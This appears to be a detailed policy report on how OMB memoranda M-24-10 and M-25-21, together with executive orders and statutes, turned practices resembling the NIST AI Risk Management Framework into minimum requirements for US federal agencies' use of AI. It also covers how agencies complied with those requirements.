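# How White House memoranda and federal procurement turned NIST AI risk management practices into requirements for US agencies

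## The NIST framework and the orders behind the memoranda, 2020 to 2023

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. Since 2024, however, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has required federal agencies to follow practices that resemble parts of the framework whenever they use AI in ways that can seriously affect people. These practices include testing AI before use and monitoring it afterwards. OMB set the requirements in a March 2024 memorandum, which it replaced in April 2025. Separate memoranda on purchasing extend the practices to AI that agencies buy.

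The requirements for agencies grew out of two presidential orders and two statutes. Three of the four predate the finished NIST framework, and only the most recent names it, so it would be a little too simple to say that a voluntary standard became law.

### What the framework contains

Congress commissioned the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023) is meant as a resource for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST gathered views on it through a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts.

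The core of the document is a set of 72 numbered outcomes, which NIST sorted into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the whole organisation. One outcome (GOVERN 1.6) is a mechanism for keeping an inventory of AI systems.
- Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the people it might affect. Under MAP 3.5, the organisation defines and documents how humans will oversee the system.
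- Measure covers testing and tracking. Under MEASURE 2.4, the organisation monitors how the system behaves once it is in production.
- Manage covers what to do about the risks. Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation has a way to switch off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know that this is their job.

NIST describes the framework as voluntary, cautions that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and lets users apply some categories and skip others. The outcomes describe a finished state and set no deadlines. NIST had not yet evaluated whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and listed that as future work.

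One further choice mattered a good deal for what followed. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, take this to mean that an organisation with a high tolerance could implement the framework successfully while taking few or no steps to manage risk. (Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write the White House white paper that was the other main source for OMB's practices, and she contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she is not a neutral judge of the framework.)

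Friedler and Selbst's reading is slightly harsh, because NIST also advises organisations to halt development and deployment where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and to follow any existing legal requirements on risk tolerance. But they are right about ordinary cases, such as an agency whose fraud-detection model is somewhat inaccurate. The framework leaves the agency to decide how much error is too much. If the government wanted the same limit across all its agencies, somebody with authority over them had to set it.

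### Why OMB can bind agencies, and whom it answers to

OMB carries out the President's policies for the internal running of the federal government. It has a budget side and a management side. As Friedler and Selbst explain, federal law gives OMB's Deputy Director for Management functions that include procurement policy and information policy, and OMB regularly issues management memoranda to perform them. They call the AI memoranda "binding guidance", which describes the arrangement fairly well because OMB tells agencies what they must achieve and leaves much of the method to them.

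OMB's memoranda bind agencies because OMB acts for the President, who directs the executive branch. They are also binding because Congress has told OMB to issue guidance on AI and told the head of each agency to publish a plan for becoming consistent with it.

Members of the public get no corresponding right. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), the earlier of the two AI orders, says that it "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" enforceable in court against the United States. Neither of the two statutes has a clause allowing individuals to sue over an agency's failure to comply. A memorandum written under such orders and statutes probably creates no enforceable rights either. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an agency's AI may well have a claim under other law, such as an anti-discrimination statute. But OMB's memorandum is an instruction from one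 part of the executive branch to the others, and its enforcement depends on OMB, officials within each agency, and any pressure created by public reporting.

### One order and two statutes, 2020 to 2022

President Trump signed Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. It covers most civilian agencies but leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and the independent regulatory agencies. Under it, agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles when they design, develop, acquire or use AI. Their use of it must be:

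1. lawful and respectful of the nation's values;
2. purposeful and performance-driven;
3. accurate, reliable and effective;
4. safe, secure and resilient;
5. understandable;
6. responsible and traceable;
7. regularly monitored;
8. transparent;
9. accountable.

The text under the seventh principle is worth comparing with the framework. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST used the same three verbs, in the same order, for MANAGE 2.4 two years later. So at least one practice that looks like voluntary NIST advice hardened into a federal requirement had in fact appeared in a presidential order before NIST published it. (NIST may have copied the order, or both may have drawn on something older.)

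The order also required each agency to compile a yearly use case inventory, a list of its current and planned uses of AI, and publish it as far as the law allowed. The agency then had 120 days to plan how to bring any application inconsistent with the order into compliance or retire it. The order was weaker on implementation, asking agencies only to "strive to implement" the approved plans within 180 days, subject to the resources they already had. OMB had to post a roadmap of the policy guidance it intended to write.

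Congress acted 24 days after the order. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which now appears with its 2022 successor in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title, gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum to the head of every agency, after publishing a draft for comment. The memorandum had to do four things:

- inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, including which officials are responsible for it;
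- recommend ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security;
- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- provide a template for agencies' plans.

Within 180 days of the memorandum, each agency had to publish either a plan to comply with it or a written statement that the agency did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

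Congress required OMB to issue guidance and agencies to respond to it, but it did not set minimum practices or order any agency to stop using a non-compliant system. The executive branch added both requirements later.

The Advancing American AI Act, enacted on December 23, 2022, required OMB, in writing the memorandum, to consider the nine principles of Order 13960, the recommended practices of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (a temporary advisory body), and input from industry, academia and civil rights experts, among others. The Act made the use case inventory a statutory requirement for five years, with exceptions for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also gave OMB a year to develop a way to ensure that contracts for AI systems and services align with its guidance, protect privacy and civil rights, specify who owns the data, and address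 the security of training data and algorithms. This contracting provision expires in December 2027, five years after enactment.

Neither statute mentions the AI RMF. NIST's director is mentioned once, as one of four officials whom OMB must consult about securing AI systems in contracts. Timing partly explains the framework's omission, since NIST published the finished version a month after the second Act. Congress commissioned the framework in one law and the OMB guidance in others, which did not require agencies or their contractors to follow the framework.

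### Order 14110 and the six practices

President Biden connected the NIST framework to requirements for agencies in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025. The order could also draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services: safe and effective systems; protection against algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback.

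Section 10.1(b) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance to agencies. The guidance had to provide for a Chief AI Officer at each agency, a list of uses that OMB would presume to affect rights or safety, and public reporting on compliance. Item (iv) called for "required minimum risk-management practices" for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the AI RMF.

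The order does not assign each practice to one source or the other. The table lists the six practices beside the closest outcomes in the AI RMF.

| Practice listed in Order 14110 | Closest outcomes in the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Conducting public consultation | GOVERN 5.1: collect and use feedback from people outside the development team. MEASURE 1.3: consult affected communities as necessary, given the organisation's risk tolerance |
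| Assessing data quality | MAP 2.3: document how data were collected and selected, including whether they are representative and suitable |
| Assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination | MEASURE 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias and document the results |
| Providing notice of the use of AI | No direct counterpart. MEASURE 2.8: examine risks associated with transparency |
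| Continuously monitoring and evaluating deployed AI | MEASURE 2.4: monitor the system in production. MANAGE 4.1: carry out monitoring plans after deployment |
| Granting human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI | MEASURE 3.3: let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. MANAGE 4.1: provide for appeal and override |

The monitoring practice can fairly be described as "derived from" the framework, although Order 13960 had already called for regular monitoring in 2020. That description is a stretch for notice, which is one of the Blueprint's five principles, because none of the framework's 72 outcomes is that people learn an AI system is being used on them. The framework and the 2023 order differ most clearly on consultation. Under the framework, how far an organisation consults affected communities depends on its own appetite for risk,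 while the order lists consultation among the practices OMB is to make compulsory.

The order required OMB to specify all of its guidance "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and it further qualified the six practices with "where appropriate". OMB therefore had to set some minimum practices but had considerable discretion over these six. For AI that agencies buy, the order called only for recommendations on applying the minimum practices. It left AI used in national security systems to a separate memorandum.

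Within 90 days of OMB's guidance, NIST had to develop guidelines and tools to help agencies carry out the minimum practices. The order did not direct agencies to adopt the AI RMF itself.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its draft memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on November 1, 2023, two days after the order. A 26-page memorandum for the whole government would take longer than that to write, and Friedler and Selbst conclude that work on it was clearly under way before the order. The White House had announced in May 2023 that a draft was coming. The draft cited both statutes as well as the order as its basis, and this overlap in authority became important once the order was no longer in effect. The draft also covered the independent regulatory agencies that Order 13960 had left out.

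### How well agencies followed the earlier mandates

The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue a draft memorandum by June 2021 and the final version by September 2021. OMB issued the draft more than two years late and the final version two and a half years late. Congress had also set a December 2023 deadline for the contracting provision of the 2022 Act, but the timetable in Order 14110 gave OMB until September 2024.

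The agencies' record also looks poor, though the evidence is limited. According to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI governance in federal grantmaking, Stanford University researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined the early use case inventories and found that nearly half of agencies had left out known uses of machine learning. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Both figures probably come from the same Stanford project, in which case they don't independently confirm each other. The true share of requirements implemented may also be higher, because an agency may have met a requirement without publishing proof. Omitting known uses from the inventories is harder to excuse, although *One Bad NOFO?* attributes it partly to disagreement among officials about what counts as AI.

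Some agencies did produce the plans Order 13960 asked for. Friedler and Selbst cite plans from NASA, dated September 2022, and from the Treasury, dated December 2022. If every step had followed the order's original timetable, such plans would have been due around the end of November 2021.

The Blueprint, which was not binding, seems to have had even less effect. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) reviewed the public records of 15 federal departments for responses to it and found limited evidence that it had directly influenced what they did. Much of the relevant work had begun before the Blueprint or had other motives, including compliance with earlier executive orders. The paper suggests that direct orders probably carried more weight with agencies, but cautions that a firm answer would need more rigorous study. If direct orders did carry more weight, moving the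 Blueprint's protections into an OMB memorandum made sense. But the missing inventory entries suggest that an order alone was not enough, at least when an agency could ignore it and keep using its AI.

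## The 2024 memorandum: what it required and where the practices came from

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. It set minimum practices for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to follow the practices or stop using the AI. This requirement was much firmer than Order 13960, which had only asked agencies to "strive" to carry out their plans.

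One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB had the statutory power to make agencies stop using AI. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published response to comments, OMB relied on the two AI statutes and on its older authority to set binding policy for agencies' information technology. The older authority is probably the strongest basis, because the AI in Government Act calls for guidance but does not mention bans, and the words OMB quoted from the Advancing American AI Act are a catch-all clause within the contracting provision. Other commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, so a non-compliant agency that failed to stop using its AI as required faced no fixed penalty.

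### Which AI the memorandum covered

OMB defined two categories. Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing or employment; or
- access to critical government resources or services.

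AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets.

OMB did not define "principal basis", so its meaning is open to argument. The Social Security Administration, for example, uses software called Insight to analyse the text of disability decisions and alert staff to possible problems. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, a review for the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) argues that Insight is rights-impacting because analysts use it when they recommend whether to uphold or reverse a decision. The agency could answer that its analysts read the whole case and that Insight's alerts are only one input.

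OMB limited such arguments by listing 28 groups of purposes, 14 for each category, that it presumed to be covered. They include running the safety functions of dams and power grids, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, screening tenants and deciding who is eligible for critical services. Medical diagnosis is on both lists. The presumption also has a lower threshold than the definitions, since the AI need only "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Insight probably meets that threshold. If so, the agency's Chief AI Officer would have to determine in writing that Insight is not covered before the agency could skip the minimum practices.

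### Exits from the minimum practices

An agency with covered AI could avoid or postpone some of the practices in three ways:

- A determination took a presumed use out of both categories. The Chief AI Officer had to document a risk assessment of the particular system and its setting, and conclude that it met neither definition.
- A waiver exempted a specific application from one or more practices. The Chief AI Officer had to find in writing that following the practice would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights at greater risk, or that it would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work.
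- An extension gave the agency up to one more year for a particular use that could not feasibly comply in time. Only OMB could grant it, agencies had to apply before October 15, 2024, and OMB would not renew it.

Determinations and waivers did not need OMB's approval, but the Chief AI Officer had to report each one to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary where the law allowed. OMB strengthened the rules on certifying and publishing waivers after commenters complained that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion, but it kept the waivers and set no time limit on them.

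In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found 80 Chief AI Officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024. Of these, 71 also held another senior post, most often Chief Information Officer. Some interviewees defended the arrangement as practical, given tight deadlines and little money. But an official responsible for an agency's technology could also be the one deciding whether to exempt it from the required practices.

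The memorandum did not apply to national security systems, and the Intelligence Community did not have to follow the minimum practices. An agency could also skip the practices when it was only evaluating a product before buying it, or testing a system under controlled conditions to comply with them. Some commenters feared that agencies would shield law enforcement or immigration systems by citing a trivial national security purpose. OMB replied that Order 14110 had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum, and that federal law limits which systems an agency can designate as such.

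### The fifteen practices

Nine practices applied to both categories. Before using the AI, an agency had to:

1. complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data;
2. test it in a real-world context;
3. have it reviewed by an office not directly involved in developing it.

While using it, the agency had to:

4. monitor its performance and its effects on rights and safety;
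5. review the risks at least once a year and after significant changes;
6. mitigate new risks;
7. train and assess the people who operate it;
8. provide extra human oversight for decisions with a significant impact;
9. give public notice and describe the system in plain language.

Rights-impacting AI needed six more. Two came before use:

10. check for disparities between demographic groups and mitigate discrimination;
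11. consult affected communities and the public.

The other four continued during use:

12. monitor for discrimination;
13. notify people of adverse decisions;
14. offer human reconsideration and a remedy;
15. let people opt out in favour of a human alternative.

The steps were compulsory, but OMB was less strict about what agencies did after a bad result. An agency "must" complete the impact assessment, but OMB said only that it "should not" use the AI if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks. If the risks exceed "an acceptable level" and the agency cannot reduce them enough, however, it must stop using the AI as soon as practicable. OMB did not say what level is acceptable, so agencies kept much of the discretion over risk tolerance that NIST had left them.

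### An example: scoring applications for a housing benefit

Suppose a federal agency buys a model to score housing benefit applications, and its caseworkers nearly always follow the score. The vendor treats the code and training data as trade secrets.

The agency must first classify the system. The model is rights-impacting because its score is a principal basis for decisions about individual applicants, and OMB's definition includes public housing among critical resources. All fifteen practices therefore apply. If the score only set the order in which caseworkers read the files, the Chief AI Officer might be able to justify a determination that the model is not rights-impacting. If a city housing authority ran the same model with federal money, the practices would not apply, although OMB encouraged agencies to consider them when choosing criteria for federal funding.

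In the impact assessment, the agency must document what it expects to gain, such as shorter waiting times, and what could go wrong. It must also assess the data behind the model, which is difficult if the vendor keeps them secret. If the agency makes a reasonable effort to get the data and fails, it must obtain enough descriptive information to document where the data came from and how well they represent the people who apply. Commenters had objected that vendors could not document huge training sets exhaustively and might have to reveal trade secrets. In response, OMB in effect accepted a detailed summary. If the vendor refuses to provide even that, the agency cannot complete the assessment, so it may not use the model without a waiver or an extension.

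If the agency cannot see the code, it must test the system another way, such as by submitting applications to the model and checking the scores, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. The first method is probably safer, since a vendor that holds the test data could train the model on them. An office that did not help develop the system must then review the assessment and the results. That office can belong to the same agency, so the review is only partly independent.

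The agency must also compare the model's performance across demographic groups. The model might, for example, give low scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods, with neighbourhood acting as a proxy for race. OMB said agencies "should" look for such proxies. If the result is unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, the agency must mitigate it. If it cannot adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the model for decisions. Before launch, the agency must consult the people affected, for example through a public meeting with tenants and applicants, and ask for their views on matters like how to opt out.

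Once the model is running, the agency must train caseworkers not to trust the score too readily, monitor the results, and repeat the real-world test at least once a year. It must tell applicants that it is using AI. If it refuses someone because of the score, it must send them a notice with a way to contact the agency and details of any right to appeal. OMB did not add a duty to explain the refusal, but the agency must still give any explanation that other laws require. The agency must let applicants ask for a human to reconsider the case, or opt out of the model, only "where practicable". The Chief AI Officer can also waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency.

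### How closely the practices match the AI RMF

The table groups the fifteen practices and sets them beside the functions of the AI RMF.

| Practices in M-24-10 | Nearest AI RMF function | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, including data quality | Map | Closely. OMB specifies what the agency must document |
| Real-world testing and independent evaluation | Measure | Closely |
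| Monitoring, yearly review and mitigation of new risks | Measure and Manage | Closely. OMB adds a minimum frequency |
| Operator training and human oversight | Govern and Map | Closely |
| Assessing, mitigating and monitoring discrimination | Measure | Partly. NIST's outcome is to evaluate bias and document the results, while OMB also requires mitigation |
| Consulting affected communities | Govern and Measure | Partly. NIST lets consultation depend on the organisation's risk tolerance |
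| Human reconsideration and remedy | Measure and Manage | Closely |
| Public notice and notice of adverse decisions | None | No direct counterpart |
| Opting out | None | No counterpart |

The general practices match the AI RMF closely, while those that give something to the individual match it less closely. An agency could follow all fifteen practices without adopting much of the AI RMF, because they leave out many of its 72 outcomes, such as assessing an AI system's environmental impact (MEASURE 2.12). Commenters asked OMB to add environmental impact to the required risk assessment, but OMB put it in its purchasing advice instead.

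OMB mentioned the AI RMF itself in section 5(c), just before the list of practices. Agencies "are encouraged" to incorporate additional best practices "as appropriate", and OMB gave the AI RMF, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and international standards as examples. OMB deliberately chose not to require the framework. When a few commenters suggested incorporating it in the memorandum, OMB pointed to this encouragement. The framework therefore remained voluntary for agencies, even where they had to do much of what it recommends.

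### The case for the Blueprint as the main source

Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB drew on the Blueprint more than on the AI RMF. Friedler worked on both the Blueprint and the memorandum, so she has inside knowledge but also a stake in the answer. Part of their case is that the memorandum and the Blueprint take a similar approach. Both name the kinds of impact that call for protection, while the AI RMF does not.

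The wording is better evidence, and it leaves little doubt that OMB's drafters worked from the Blueprint's text. OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI has the same three groups as the Blueprint's definition of its scope, with slight changes. Under both documents, testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available" and test conditions should "mirror as closely as possible" those of actual use. Both also provide human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to "appeal or contest" a result.

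Friedler and Selbst's side-by-side comparison of the testing passages covers only the Blueprint and the memorandum, so it is weaker evidence of how much the AI RMF contributed. It also doesn't establish where the ideas began, and Friedler and Selbst trace the Blueprint to years of earlier work by civil society, researchers, companies and government. Order 14110 credited the Blueprint and the AI RMF jointly for its six practices, and OMB included all six in the memorandum in some form.

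OMB also left out or weakened parts of the Blueprint. The Blueprint applies to systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people, which is broader than OMB's principal-basis test. Data privacy is one of its five principles, but none of OMB's fifteen practices is mainly about privacy. Friedler and Selbst's anecdotal explanation is that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already provided the necessary protections.

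Their argument is convincing for notice and opting out, which the AI RMF lacks, and for much of the memorandum's language. It is less convincing for testing, monitoring and human oversight, because OMB could have taken the substance of these from either document or, for monitoring, from Order 13960.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

By late September 2024, agencies had to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use covered AI and did not expect to. By October 20, Wang and colleagues found 42 plans and 13 such statements. All 24 of the larger agencies that by law have a Chief Financial Officer had published plans, five of them late. The response rate for these and the other large independent agencies together was 86 percent, compared with 12 percent for the plans that a 2019 order on AI had required.

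Several agencies also adopted the AI RMF, although OMB had only encouraged it. Tobin-Miyaji reviewed 31 plans and reported "wide adoption", naming the Federal Reserve Board and the Departments of Housing and Urban Development, State and Energy. The State Department's plan (Graviss, 2024, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*) is the clearest case. The department described an independent testing team that works by "operationalizing the risk management practices established in" the AI RMF, in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

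These plans are the best evidence that the framework became effectively compulsory, but they support only a modest version of that claim. An agency that writes the AI RMF into its internal rules can make its own staff follow it, but M-24-10 gave OMB no grounds to object if another agency ignored the framework and met the minimum practices some other way. The plans were also promises, often vague ones. Tobin-Miyaji, who counted the Department of Energy among the adopters, complained that the section of its plan on the minimum practices mostly repeated OMB's requirements.

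The inventories are a better guide to what agencies did. FedScoop counted 1,757 publicly reported uses of AI from 37 agencies in the consolidated 2024 inventory, up from 710 a year earlier. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, as of December 16, 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, and 206 of these had received extensions.

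The December 1 deadline therefore did not apply to about nine in ten covered uses. In *AI in Action*, the Federal Chief Information Officer's summary, Martorana (2025) wrote that OMB granted extensions "in select cases", which understates how common they were. But she also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent, so many of the extensions probably covered a few missing practices rather than all of them. OMB also considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical government work. That was sensible, but it made the threat of a shutdown weakest for the systems agencies depended on most.

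Waivers are harder to count because OMB's public summaries of the inventory give no total, although OMB told agencies to report them (*Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, 2024). The Department of Defense, which does not have to inventory its individual uses, said it had no waivers to report and would not issue any for the time being (*Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, 2024).

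By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had grown to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, of which 351 were covered. The number of covered uses had risen by 124 since the December count, exactly the number listed for the Department of Justice, so Justice was probably missing from that count. Justice and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 145, accounted for about three quarters of all covered uses. The Department of the Interior classified none of its 180 uses as affecting rights or safety, which may be correct, but the department made that judgment itself.

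Veterans Affairs and Justice handled the practices very differently. Friedler and Selbst report that almost all of the covered uses at Veterans Affairs had extensions, but that the department had assessed the rest thoroughly. For a model that predicts suicide risk among veterans, it warned that clinicians might rely too much on the score and disclosed that the model's performance was getting worse. Justice did not ask for extensions, which made it the more compliant of the two on paper, but it entered "None" under key risks for every system in operation that it had to assess. These included biometric systems and the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, which has a known problem with false alerts.

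## The 2025 replacement and how agencies have applied it

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The 2024 memorandum remained in effect because OMB had also based it on the two AI statutes. Just Security reported soon afterwards that it was still in place, "at least for now". On January 23 the President signed Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum accordingly. On April 3, 70 days after the order, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

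Only Order 14110 had required OMB to set minimum practices, so OMB could now drop them. OMB kept them, along with the rule that an agency must stop using AI that does not comply.

M-25-21 was still in force on August 27, 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The document tells agencies that M-25-21 "controls" wherever the two differ. OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21 since.

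### What OMB kept and what it changed

OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single category called high-impact AI. Friedler and Selbst find that the two memoranda cover largely the same systems. The table compares the main rules.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect | The same |
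| Presumed uses | 28 groups. The AI need only "control or significantly influence" the outcome | 15 groups. The AI must be a principal basis |
| Who can decide that a presumed use is not covered | The Chief AI Officer | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
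| Waivers | The Chief AI Officer grants them and reports them to OMB | The same |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, on conditions |
| AI that does not comply | The agency must stop using it | The same |

OMB weakened the presumption more than the shorter list suggests. OMB now presumes a listed use to be high-impact only if the AI already serves as a principal basis, so an agency that thinks its AI merely informs a decision can argue that the presumption never applied. The Social Security Administration's Insight software, which probably met the 2024 threshold, might escape that way. (OMB does caution that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.)

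OMB also removed election infrastructure and various educational uses, such as detecting cheating, from the list. The definition still covers access to education, so educational uses can be high-impact, but agencies no longer have to presume that they are. The definition no longer includes effects on the climate and environment.

Under the seven practices, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment;
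2. complete an impact assessment, including an independent review within the agency;
3. monitor the AI for poor performance and adverse effects;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
7. let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate".

OMB cut the list from fifteen practices to seven, but the requirements shrank by less than that because it folded some of the old practices into others. Independent review, for example, is now part of the impact assessment. OMB also made small additions, such as a signature from the official who accepts the risk. But it entirely removed public notice as a minimum practice, individual notice of adverse decisions, and the chance to opt out. Friedler and Selbst see this as a move away from individual rights and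 towards managing risk in general.

Friedler and Selbst also think OMB deliberately narrowed the protections against discrimination. In 2024 agencies had to mitigate harmful bias whether or not it was illegal. M-25-21 does not contain the words "equity" or "bias", and its remaining protections concern discrimination that is already unlawful. They allow that some of the cuts may only have removed passages that became redundant when OMB merged the two categories. But they find a deliberate change more likely, partly because President Trump rejected disparate impact in Order 14281 (2025). Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory if it burdens one group more than others. It matters for AI because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

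The 2025 memorandum newly lets an agency run a pilot without meeting all the minimum practices, if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, give people enough notice to opt in or out. People in a pilot therefore have a stronger claim to an opt-out than people subject to the finished system. OMB did not say how large or how long a pilot can be.

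For the agency that scores housing benefit applications, the main change is that it has fewer duties to applicants. Unless another law requires it, the agency no longer has to tell applicants that it uses AI, notify those it refuses because of the score, or let them opt out. Instead of consulting tenants before launch, it can use something like a feedback form. It no longer has to compare the model's performance across demographic groups as a separate step, although its impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and any plan to mitigate unlawful discrimination. A refused applicant may still be able to appeal, but might never learn that the agency used a score.

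### What carries the AI RMF now

M-25-21 does not mention NIST or the AI RMF. OMB dropped the passage in the 2024 memo that encouraged agencies to draw on the framework, and cited the two AI statutes and Executive Orders 13960 and 14179 as the basis for the new memo.

Even so, the required practices now resemble the framework more closely than they did in 2024. OMB removed the notice and opt-out requirements, which the framework lacks, and kept the practices that match it closely, such as testing and monitoring. This is probably a side effect of cutting protections for individuals, most of which had come from the Blueprint. There is no sign that OMB was trying to move closer to NIST.

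Each agency now decides whether to use the framework by name. OMB encourages agencies to continue developing their own practices, and to keep existing AI principles and guidelines that do not conflict with M-25-21. The State Department, which based its testing on the AI RMF in 2024, could therefore continue doing so. But OMB no longer suggests that other agencies use the framework, and it supplies the template for their compliance plans. OPM's plan, for instance, has headings for determinations, waivers and the termination of non-compliant AI, which are OMB's topics and do not correspond to NIST's four functions.

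The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A revision could affect agencies that have written the framework into their internal rules. It would not change the seven practices, because OMB did not tie them to the framework.

### Why so much of the 2024 memorandum survived

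The two administrations disagreed about equity and how far to restrain AI, so the degree of continuity is surprising. Friedler and Selbst explain it by describing the memoranda as "intermediate instruments", documents that turn general principles into steps staff can carry out.

Their argument starts from the variety of government work. The Department of the Interior uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to predict suicide risk. Officials in either department could not work out what to do in practice from a principle such as "accurate, reliable and effective", and OMB cannot write a separate policy for each of several thousand uses. It therefore set the procedure (test, assess, monitor) and left the content to people who know the field. An administration that wanted agencies to use AI consistently would need a similar procedure whatever its politics.

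This is a good explanation of why there is still a memorandum, but a weaker one of why the new version is so similar, because the Trump administration could have chosen a different design. Friedler and Selbst themselves describe one used in Canada, where officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. The score determines which safeguards apply and how senior the approving official must be.

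Friedler and Selbst concede two more mundane explanations in a footnote. One is continuity of staff, since Lynne Parker worked on AI in the White House science office under both presidents, and Michael Kratsios, who now runs that office, was chief technology officer in President Trump's first term. The other is that OMB had already drafted a long memorandum and taken public comments on it, so revising it was less work than starting again. The second explanation seems better, because OMB, not the science office, wrote the memorandum, and the text looks like an edit of the old one. OMB cut it from about 14,700 words to 9,700 and kept or rearranged much of the wording. The statutes must have helped as well, because Congress had ordered OMB to have a memorandum.

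### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the practices. Unlike in 2024, it did not provide for extensions.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventories. It reported a rise of 105 percent, based on the incomplete total from December 2024. Against the later total of 2,133, the rise is 69 percent. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies had classed 445 uses, or 12.3 percent of the inventory, as high-impact. A year earlier, 16.5 percent were classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

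Part of this fall comes from NASA, which went from 18 reported uses to 425, only one of them high-impact. NASA said it had started to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the high-impact share is about 14 percent.

Reclassification accounts for some of the rest. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept their designation and 32 lost it, including nine Department of Justice law enforcement uses. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the designation.

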